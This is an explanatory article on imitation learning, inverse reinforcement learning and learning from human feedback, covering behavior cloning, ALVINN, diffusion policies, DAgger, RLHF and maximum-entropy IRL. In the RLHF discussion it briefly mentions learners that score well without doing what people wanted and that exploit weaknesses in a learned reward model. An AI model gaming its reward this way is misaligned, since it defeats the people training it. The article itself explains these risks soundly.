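# Learning from Demonstration and Learning from Human Feedback: Imitation, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Optimal Control

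## What a demonstration and a judgment each tell a learner

Learning from demonstration and learning from human feedback are two families of methods for teaching a machine a task that is hard to program. In the first, a person does the task while a computer records it. In the second, the machine attempts the task and a person judges the attempts. Both are closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer has to write the scoring rule, but these methods use a person's behavior or opinion instead.

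Whether people can teach a task by demonstration or by judgment depends partly on what they can do. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, distinguish tasks that people perform easily but cannot explain, such as reading printed characters, from tasks that few people can perform but that people can still score, such as master-level chess or running a national power grid. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used about an hour of human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to demonstrate by working the robot's joints by hand. People can both perform and judge many other tasks passably, so someone has to choose which way to teach them.

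### A cart and a pole

A small balancing task is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the pole falls over unless something keeps pushing the cart back under it. The numbers below come from *Cart Pole*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a standard simulated version.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, described here by four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* is what the learner does in that state, here a push of fixed force to the left or right. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. A crude example is "push toward the side the pole is leaning." A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one attempt: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The *horizon* is the number of steps in an attempt, at most 500 here. The attempt ends early if the pole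 tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle.

A *reward function* scores each step, and the *return* is the total over the trajectory. The standard reward is +1 for every step, so an attempt that fails on step 120 has a return of 120 and a perfect one has a return of 500. The documentation also offers a reward function that gives −1 for the step on which the attempt fails and 0 for every other step. Under this function, attempts that fail on steps 120 and 400 both have a return of −1, although their returns differ by 280 under the standard one. An attempt that lasts all 500 steps earns the maximum under both. The same behavior can therefore be the best possible under different reward functions, which matters when inferring a reward function from behavior.

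### Two records of the same task

Suppose the learner has no access to either reward function and a person has to teach it. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone had students teach Cart Pole by demonstration and by judgment. Their instruction sheet describes what each method requires at the keyboard.

The student demonstrated by steering the cart, pressing "J" to push it left and "L" to push it right. The cart repeated the last push until the student pressed the other key. At each step, the computer stored a pair (s, a), where s is the state the student faced and a is the action the student took. To teach by feedback, the student let the learner push the cart and pressed one key to reward the learner and another to punish it. Faster pressing counted as stronger approval or disapproval. This record holds triples (s, a, h),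 where s is a state the learner reached, a is the action the learner took there, and h is a number representing the student's judgment of that action.

When the pole leans three degrees to the right and is still falling, the demonstration record might contain the four numbers that describe this state and the word "right". The feedback record might contain the same four numbers, the learner's push to the left, and −1. These two entries give the learner nearly the same information because the task has only two actions, so ruling out "left" leaves "right". For a robot arm with seven joints, "bad" rules out one movement among a continuum and doesn't indicate which movement would have been good, whereas a demonstration provides a movement that a person actually chose. But the demonstrated push doesn't show how much worse the alternative was. Pushing left might have dropped the pole, or the next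 push might have fully corrected the mistake. Scores can show this difference if the learner tries enough actions.

The two records also contain different states. A competent person keeps the pole close to vertical, so the demonstrations include few examples of a pole tilted ten degrees. Knox and colleagues note that demonstrations typically cover only a small part of a task's states. When the learner is in control, its own clumsy pushes determine what the person scores. Barto and Dietterich consider this one of the key differences between supervised learning, where examples come from a fixed distribution, and reinforcement learning, where the learner chooses the points at which it receives a score.

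A score is also hard to interpret, because people react late and do not judge an action purely on its merits. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in the study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a key press referred to something between 6 and 24 decisions back. In a separate experiment from the same paper, online participants trained a virtual dog to cross a grid and scored each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. Its first step received an average of +9.8 from participants whose dog had behaved badly until then, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking that route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. At least in this small task, scores partly reflected whether the learner was improving, so a program that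 treats a score as a fixed property of the action will misinterpret it.

### Who acts, what the person supplies, and when

The phrase "demonstrations versus feedback" combines three distinctions, namely who acts (the person or the learner), what the person supplies (an action, a score or a comparison), and whether the person is present during learning. The two textbook cases differ in all three. With a recorded demonstration, the person acts, supplies actions, and can leave before training starts. With live scoring, the learner acts, and the person supplies scores and has to stay. If one method works better than the other, it is not obvious which difference explains the result. Mixed cases help separate the effects of these differences.

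| Kind of teaching | Who acts | What the person supplies | Is the person present during learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstration | Person | Actions | No |
| Live correction | Learner, until the person steps in | Actions | Yes |
| Live scoring | Learner | Scores | Yes |
| Comparison on request | Learner | Comparisons | At intervals |
| Stored comparison | Usually an earlier version of the learner | Comparisons | No |
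| Ranked demonstrations | Person | Actions and comparisons | No |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback more finely, along nine dimensions, and three of them show why corrections are hard to classify. In this scheme, a demonstration instructs, stands on its own, and concerns behavior that the learner has not produced. A comparison evaluates, sets one behavior against another, and concerns behavior that the person has observed. A correction instructs, as a demonstration does, but like a comparison it sets one behavior against another and concerns behavior that the person has observed.

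The same point appears in the formal definitions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), where a demonstration is a sample of expert behavior that does not depend on any particular trajectory of the learner, and a correction is a change that improves a flawed stretch of behavior. In practice, the learner is often a robot that has already had some training. *RoboCopilot* (2025), for instance, pre-trains a robot on demonstrations and then has it work while a person watches, ready to take over the controls when it fails. The takeover is a demonstration given during learning, and it begins in a state the robot reached through its own actions.

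A correction is also a judgment, because the person decided that the robot was doing badly enough to interrupt. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used both kinds of information in 876 corrections from 120 people. They used how people corrected the robot to build comparisons in which the corrected movement is preferred to the one the robot had planned. They used when people stepped in to build further comparisons, assuming that the robot's behavior looked worse and worse as the interruption approached or, in another variant, that it improved for a while and then declined. The comparisons based on how people corrected were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, those based on timing did well at predicting corrections, and a combination did well at both.

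Some systems keep only the judgment. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes methods that discard the person's corrective movement and train the robot only to make interruptions less likely. This protects the robot against people who interrupt at the right moment but steer badly. Other systems need less than a full action from the person. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) studies relative corrections, in which the person indicates the direction in which the action should change but not by how much. Such a correction defines a set of acceptable actions, so it gives the robot less information than a demonstrated action but more than a verdict of "bad".

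Having a person present also raises the problem of how to interpret silence, which systems handle differently. Knox and colleagues told students in a handout that giving no feedback would count as neutral. Metz and colleagues point out that when feedback is voluntary, silence can also be taken as agreement, and the survey of dexterous manipulation describes a method that treats every state without an intervention as acceptable. Recorded demonstrations avoid the problem because every step comes with an action.

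People can compare clips of a learner's behavior without watching it live. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, a person sees two clips of the learner, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, declares a tie, or declines to compare them. The system stores the clips and the judgment, leaving out pairs the person could not compare. The learner keeps practicing in the meantime, and the person sees less than 1% of what it does. If people make all the comparisons before training starts, they are not needed during training, just as they are not needed after recording a demonstration. Stored comparisons are common in the training of language models. However, the learner may come to behave in ways that none of the stored clips show. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons while the learner trained improved its performance and kept it from exploiting weaknesses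 in what it had learned about the person's preferences.

People can also compare demonstrations instead of the learner's own behavior. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) counts preferences between demonstrated trajectories as evaluative feedback, so one person can supply the demonstrations and another can rank them.

### From the signal to a policy

A learner can use demonstrations or judgments to train a policy directly. It can also use either to train a reward function first, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high return under that function.

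The direct method of learning from demonstrations of the cart is to look up the recorded states most similar to the present one and do what the person did there. The demonstration program of Knox and colleagues worked this way, which is a simple form of behavior cloning, a method that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. The indirect method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the person's pushes. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that both methods start from the same state-action pairs.

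Judgments can also be used directly or indirectly. COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses them directly. A positive score makes the action more probable in that state, a negative score makes it less probable, and the change is proportional to the score. Christiano and colleagues use judgments indirectly. They fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a person would judge behavior, so that preferred clips tend to receive higher total reward. They then train the policy to earn high reward from that model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

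| | Trains the policy directly | Trains a reward function first |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Behavior cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Judgments | COACH (MacGlashan and colleagues) | RLHF (Christiano and colleagues) |

The columns overlap. TAMER, the program that learned from the students' key presses, fits a function that predicts the person's score for each action. This function resembles a reward function, but TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted score and does not add up rewards over future steps.

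Learning a reward function is attractive mainly because the learner can then keep practicing without a teacher present. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have a person score all of it. A reward function can also be learned from several kinds of signal at once. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting different types of feedback, suggests assigning demonstrated behavior the highest possible reward when training a reward model. Another method, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Ibarz and colleagues, turns demonstrations into comparisons by assuming that a person's trajectory is always better than the learner's. This assumption is convenient early in training but becomes doubtful once the learner is good. Brown, Ek and Mullins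 (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, fit one reward function to both preferences and ranked demonstrations. With limited feedback, their method beat existing ones by a wide margin, and mixing types of feedback often helped, though not always.

### Four views of how to teach

The simplest approach is for the learner to copy the teacher. The teacher's actions already contain a solution, so the learner can predict them and do the same, without a reward function or practice. Copying can fail when the cart reaches a state where the teacher never had to act.

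Others hold that the actions matter mainly as evidence of a goal, which the learner should infer and then pursue by its own means. Inverse reinforcement learning expresses the goal as a reward function. Inverse optimal control, its counterpart in control theory, uses a cost function, which is the negative of a reward function. A learner that knows the goal can work out new pushes when the cart becomes heavier, but more than one goal may fit the pushes it has seen.

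People can often recognize good performance without being able to produce it, so they can judge a task they couldn't demonstrate. The learner acts and people score or compare its attempts, so their feedback addresses mistakes the learner actually makes. However, approval can't guide the learner until it produces something worth approving, and it may find ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

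The last view is that the learner should get demonstrations first and judgments afterwards. Demonstrations quickly bring the learner to a reasonable standard. Judgments then correct the errors that remain after copying, and may help the learner outperform its teacher. The dispute is over how much judgments still add once demonstrations are plentiful.

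## Copying the demonstrator's actions: imitation learning

In imitation learning, a learner acquires a policy from demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, motivate this approach by noting that in many domains, people can easily show the behavior they want but struggle to design a reward function that produces it. For example, someone writing a reward function for driving would have to decide how many points a smooth turn is worth against an extra meter of clearance from a parked car, and a poor choice could teach the car to drive badly. The same person could just drive while a computer records it.

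Copying also spares the learner from having to experiment, because it can finish its training before it moves. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that every attempt by a real robot takes time, equipment and energy, often needs a person to supervise it or reset the scene, and may break something. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that reinforcement learning can require thousands or millions of steps of trial and error.

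The remaining problem is ordinary supervised learning, so engineers can use the same tools they use to train image classifiers. A team can also reuse old demonstrations to train a larger network, or pool them with another team's, without asking the demonstrator for more.

### Behavior cloning step by step

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Some other forms, such as adversarial imitation, compare the learner's overall behavior with the demonstrator's, but behavior cloning only predicts actions:

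1. The programmer pools the steps of all the demonstrations into one set of M pairs (s, a).
2. The programmer chooses a model, usually a neural network, that takes in a state and gives a probability for each action. The notation π_θ(a | s) stands for the probability of action a in state s, where θ is the network's adjustable weights.
3. A training program adjusts θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ).
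4. The learner then acts alone. At each step, it feeds the current state to the network and takes the most probable action, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

Suppose the person balancing the pole pushed right in some state. If the network gives "right" a probability of 0.9 there, that pair adds about 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss grows sharply when the network gives the demonstrator's action a very low probability. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data, minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's action distributions, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions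 differ. The loss does not account for states that the demonstrator never visited, or for what happens after an action.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the policy is often modeled as a bell curve of fixed width σ around a predicted action μ_θ(s). The loss for one state-action pair is (a − μ_θ(s))²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so cloning becomes least-squares regression. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the actions recorded in that state, which can be a poor action when people solve the same problem in different ways.

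### ALVINN and the driver who never strays

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van and was one of the first cloned policies to work on real roads. *ALVINN* describes how he first trained the network on simulated images. Generating 1,200 artificial road scenes took a computer about six hours, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads performed poorly on a sharp real curve. Pomerleau then switched to training the network while a person drove the van.

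Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the network passed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels through five hidden units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The target activity for training peaked at the direction the person was steering and had the value e^(−d²/10) for a unit d places from the peak. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in the training data.

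Copying the driver would not have been enough. A competent driver, like the person balancing the pole, rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back to the middle of the road. Pomerleau used software to create them. For every camera image, it produced 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.75 meters to the left or right. It then used a simple geometric model to label each new image with the steering direction that would bring the displaced van to the point the driver had been heading for.

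A second problem was that the network could forget how to handle curves during long straight stretches. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 scenes and mostly replaced those the network already predicted well.

The shifted images worked because the geometry of a flat road is simple enough to calculate what the camera would see and how the driver should respond. There is no such formula for folding a shirt, so if a robot grabs the wrong corner, someone has to show it what to do next.

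### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

When a car is heading straight for a tree in an open field, half the demonstrators might steer left around it and half might steer right. A policy trained by least squares predicts the average of these actions, so it drives straight into the tree. Researchers call such data multimodal, meaning that the recorded actions for one state form separate clusters.

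Datres and colleagues tested this on a surgical robot whose demonstrators grasped tissue in two different ways. A regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy learned only one of them and still succeeded 85% of the time, so the robot had to choose a valid action rather than one in between, but it didn't have to reproduce the full variety of the demonstrations.

A policy can avoid averaging by dividing the range of actions into bins and predicting a probability for each, much as ALVINN's output units did. Left and right then get half the probability each, and straight ahead gets none. But thirty bins for each of a robot arm's seven joints make about 22 billion combinations. Predicting each joint separately avoids this, but it can combine half of one movement with half of another.

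Diffusion policies handle such actions by refining random numbers into an action. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to a recorded sequence of actions and trains a network to predict that noise from the noisy actions and the camera images, with squared error as the loss. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise until a clean sequence of movements remains. When a robot had to push a T-shaped block that it could approach from the left or the right, the policy learned both routes and followed only one in each attempt.

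Flow matching, a closely related method, makes it easier to see why the average disappears. It draws a random starting point z and mixes it with a recorded action a to get x = ta + (1 − t)z, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action). The network takes x, t and the state as input and learns to predict the direction a − z by least squares. To choose an action, the robot starts at a random z and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

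This still produces averages, but over the recorded actions that fit the partly formed action x. Suppose −1 means steering left around the tree, +1 means steering right, and z is drawn from a standard bell curve. At t = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the recorded action is about seven times as likely to be right as left, so the average is already 0.76. As t approaches 1, only one of the two actions remains plausible, and the average approaches that action. Starting points above zero end up at +1 and those below zero at −1.

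Chi and colleagues reported that diffusion policies beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks. Later experiments suggest that this gain came from something other than multimodality, the explanation many researchers had given. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow-matching and regression policies on 28 standard benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow matching was clearly better only on a few that demanded high precision. On one of these, hanging up a tool, replacing the flow policy's action with the average of 64 samples lowered its success rate only from 80% to 76%. The rate should have fallen much further if the samples had formed separate clusters. Pan and colleagues instead credit the combination of noise during training and repeated refinement of the action,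 with each refinement step given a training target. A two-step policy that kept these features but didn't model a distribution performed about as well as flow matching.

Datres and colleagues found little multimodality in the standard benchmarks either. They estimated between 1.0 and about 1.2 clusters of actions per state, compared with about 2.3 for the tissue-grasping data when they looked at longer sequences of movements. The tree problem can make a policy fail, but it seems to be rare in the tasks researchers usually use to compare policies.

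### DAgger: labeling the states the learner reaches

Modeling the demonstrator's actions better does nothing for states that the demonstrator never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed getting these states from the learner itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

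1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the learner clones the demonstrations.
2. The learner runs its current policy while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The computer adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. The learner retrains on the whole collection and returns to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, the programmer keeps the policy that performed best in validation.

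Behavior cloning minimizes the expected loss over states drawn from the expert's trajectories, whereas DAgger is designed to achieve a low loss over states drawn from the learner's own trajectories. Because the learner's states change whenever its policy changes, DAgger needs several rounds and keeps the old data when it adds new data.

A poor early policy may mostly visit states that a better one would never reach. DAgger therefore has an optional setting, β, the probability that the expert's action controls the system at each step. β starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 over the rounds.

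Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart could fall off. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost stopped falling after five rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to jump over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's later rounds supplied those examples. Ross and colleagues also proved bounds on DAgger's errors that can be better than those for cloning, although Foster and colleagues argue that the gap is smaller than people had thought.

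### Letting the person take over

The expert in the Mario game could label any state instantly, but people find this harder. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that a driver whose steering wheel has no effect on the car can't feel whether a correction is working. If control switches at random between the driver and the learner, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may start to oversteer. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly from memory, so they may label the same state differently at different times.

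In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version, the learner drives alone until the person thinks the situation is becoming unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety, and returns control to the learner. The computer records only the person's actions during these recoveries, adds them to the original demonstrations, and retrains the policy after each round.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a road with parked cars to weave between. All the policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions, and each method then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made people's labels worse. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy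 left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither, but the test was too short to rank the methods. HG-DAgger also needs a person who can spot danger and react in time, which rules out some tasks.

Both versions of DAgger need a teacher during training, so they can't learn entirely from stored recordings. They are still imitation learning, because the policy learns from the actions people supply and not from scores. HG-DAgger uses the judgment implied by a takeover only to estimate risk. It trains several networks and sets a threshold based on how much they disagree when people step in. In simulation, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started from states where disagreement exceeded this threshold.

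### Copying in current robots

Robotics laboratories now use these methods routinely. In a typical setup, *ForceFlow* (2026) collected 50 to 100 demonstrations per task by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse or a virtual-reality headset, then trained a flow-matching policy for eight to ten hours. Like most such policies, this one generates several future actions at once.

Other systems add corrections after cloning. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) does this with two-armed household robots. *FlowPRO* (2026) also begins with cloning and has people intervene by remote control, but it turns the interventions into pairs of better and worse behavior, so its second stage learns from comparisons as well as actions.

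The largest models serve many tasks and robots. The company Physical Intelligence's π0 introduced a component that uses flow matching to turn noise into movements, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains. A newer model from the company pairs a four-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter component that generates movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that this model matches specialists fine-tuned for individual tasks. The model also enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry-folding data for that robot. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside users upload their own data and fine-tune its models, so they can build on behavior that other people taught.

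### What copying requires

The demonstrator has to be competent, because the loss treats every recorded action as correct. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that weak demonstrators pass on their errors, and that imitation learning generally isn't designed to outperform the expert. Even good demonstrators make mistakes, so Pomerleau replaced some of the scenes in ALVINN's buffer at random to keep the driver's momentary errors from accumulating.

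The person also needs a practical way to control the learner's body, and remote control can take a lot of labor. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) used a remote-control setup that occupied two people and a robot and needed a trained operator, so an hour of one person's work yielded only 14 minutes of demonstrations. The same hour yielded 45 minutes of video of people doing the tasks with their own hands. People also work faster than remote-controlled robots, so the video contained more than five times as many completed demonstrations. But a video of a hand doesn't contain robot actions, so the hand's movements have to be translated into them.

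Finally, the learner has to observe whatever the demonstrator was reacting to. If a driver brakes because of a siren and the learner has only a camera, the recordings show a car braking for no visible reason. A policy trained on them will not brake in response to the siren. A regression policy will instead brake slightly whenever the road looks similar, while a diffusion policy may brake hard on some occasions and not at all on others.

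A learner that shares the demonstrator's view can still rely on the wrong part of it. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training ALVINN on a faint dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

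## Inferring the goal behind the actions: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the demonstrator's goal from demonstrations and express it as a reward function. On the dirt road where ALVINN swerved, the driver's goal was to keep the van in the middle, whichever direction it was going. A learner that knew this goal could have worked out how to steer on the return trip, provided it could still find the road in the camera image.

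Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning for machine learning, decades after Rudolf Kalman had posed a version of it in control theory. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their scientific motivation was that the reward function of an animal or a person is unknown, and their practical one was that an apprentice could use the inferred reward function to learn a skill. An apprentice could also copy the policy directly, but Ng and Russell argued that a reward function often describes the same behavior much more concisely.

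In route finding, a table of rewards can be much smaller than a table of actions. For a town with 1,000 junctions and three possible turns at each, the rewards take 3,000 numbers, plus a rule that the trip ends at the destination. A table of actions needs an entry for every turn at every junction for every destination, or three million entries. If a road closes, many of these entries become wrong, while the rewards for the other roads remain correct.

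Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar case about highway driving, where repeating an expert's trajectory is useless because the traffic is different every time. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and said that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes this. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, still give transfer to new environments and constraints as the reason to use IRL, but point out that reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different policies in the new setting.

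### Which rewards make the behavior optimal

Ng and Russell began by asking which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In their answer, R lists the reward for being in each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. P_a is a table of the probabilities that action a leads from each state to each possible next state, and P_a(s) is its row for state s.

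Let a₁ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the states that follow, so V = R + γP_{a₁}V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrator's policy is optimal when, in every state, a₁ leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

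(P_{a₁}(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state s and every other action a.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the demonstrator did. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. Any reward that is equal in all states is degenerate for the same reason.

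Suppose a person is in one of two rooms, A or B, and can stay or switch at each step. The person always goes to B and stays there. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 10r_B and A is worth r_A + 9r_B, so the condition reduces to r_B ≥ r_A. Rewards of 0 and 1 for A and B satisfy it, but so do −3 and 100, or 5 and 5. We can infer from the demonstrations that B is at least as good as A, but not how large the difference is.

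Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for reward functions that clearly separate the demonstrated policy from other policies. Their linear program maximizes the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next-best one, summed over states, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. It also caps the size of each reward. In the two rooms, with a cap of 1 and λ = 1, it assigns a reward of −1 to A and +1 to B. If λ is greater than 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the rewards are zero everywhere again. The program gives a unique answer here, but that answer depends as much on the preferences built into the program as on the person's behavior.

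### Matching features instead of finding the true reward

Abbeel and Ng showed how to learn a good policy without determining which reward is correct. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights w set how much each feature matters. The programmer supplies the features, and the expert's behavior is the only evidence about the weights.

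The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Because the weights are the same at every step, they factor out of the sum, and the expected return is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations match only approximately, the gap in expected return is |w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)|, which is at most the length of w times the distance between μ(π) and μ(expert). If w has length at most 1, a learner whose feature expectations are within 0.01 of the expert's has an expected return at most 0.01 below the expert's.

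Their algorithm closes this distance in rounds:

1. The program picks an arbitrary policy and estimates its feature expectations.
2. It finds the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds this policy to the collection, and returns to step 2.

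When the program stops, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights. A person can inspect the policies and pick it out. Alternatively, the program can draw one of the policies at random before each attempt, with probabilities chosen so that the average features are close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Their test world was a grid of 16,384 cells divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block, so the learner had to match 64 totals rather than learn an action for every cell. The guarantee weakens if the expert also cares about something the features leave out, because the learner's shortfall can then grow in proportion to how much that thing affects the reward.

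The algorithm may also stop with weights quite unlike the expert's, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledge. This does no harm in the environment where the learner matched the features, but it weakens the argument from transfer, because wrong weights can produce bad behavior in other environments.

### Maximum entropy: better trajectories are more probable

A margin method looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than every alternative, but people are inconsistent, and a driver who usually takes one road home sometimes takes another. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modeled noisy data on drivers' routes by assigning a probability to each trajectory instead of picking a single best one.

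Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a trajectory ζ, without discounting, and let f̃ be their average over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories have f̃ as their average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond what the data require. So the task is to maximize −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier θ for each feature and another, ν, for the total probability, setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

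−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + ν = 0, and therefore P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers turn out to be reward weights, and θ·f(ζ) is the return. Researchers call a person who chooses in this way noisily rational: options with a higher return are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still occur.

The remaining job is to find θ. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is the average of the features under the current model. The gradient is therefore

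f̃ − E_θ[f],

the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

Suppose a driver has two routes to work and takes the main road on eight days out of ten.

| | Minutes | Difficult turns | Driver's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 12 | 1 | 80% |
| Back streets | 10 | 4 | 20% |

The demonstrated averages are 11.6 minutes and 1.6 turns. Suppose the initial weights are −1 per minute and 0 per turn, so that only time matters. The return is then −12 for the main road and −10 for the other route, and the model gives the main road a probability of e⁻¹²/(e⁻¹² + e⁻¹⁰), or about 12%. The model's averages are therefore 10.24 minutes and 3.64 turns. The gradient is 11.6 − 10.24 = 1.36 for minutes and 1.6 − 3.64 = −2.04 for turns. A step of one-tenth of the gradient changes the weights to about −0.86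 and −0.20. Turns now lower the return, and the probability of the main road rises to 25%.

Repeating the update brings the probability to 80%, with weights of about −0.48 per minute and −0.78 per turn. But weights of −1 and −1.13 would also give 80%. Under the first pair, avoiding a turn is worth 1.6 minutes of driving, and under the second it is worth 1.1. If the city opens a 13.5-minute route with no difficult turns, that route scores higher than the main road under the first pair but not under the second. More days of driving on the same two routes would never show which pair is right, though seeing the driver choose among other routes could.

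The formula for P(ζ) applies to deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. On an icy road, a trajectory also depends on luck, and a model that makes high-return trajectories more probable would treat good luck as something the driver can choose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a risk-seeking bias. Ziebart and other colleagues removed this bias in 2010 by maximizing causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the person's actions but not in the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

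### The same equations in economics

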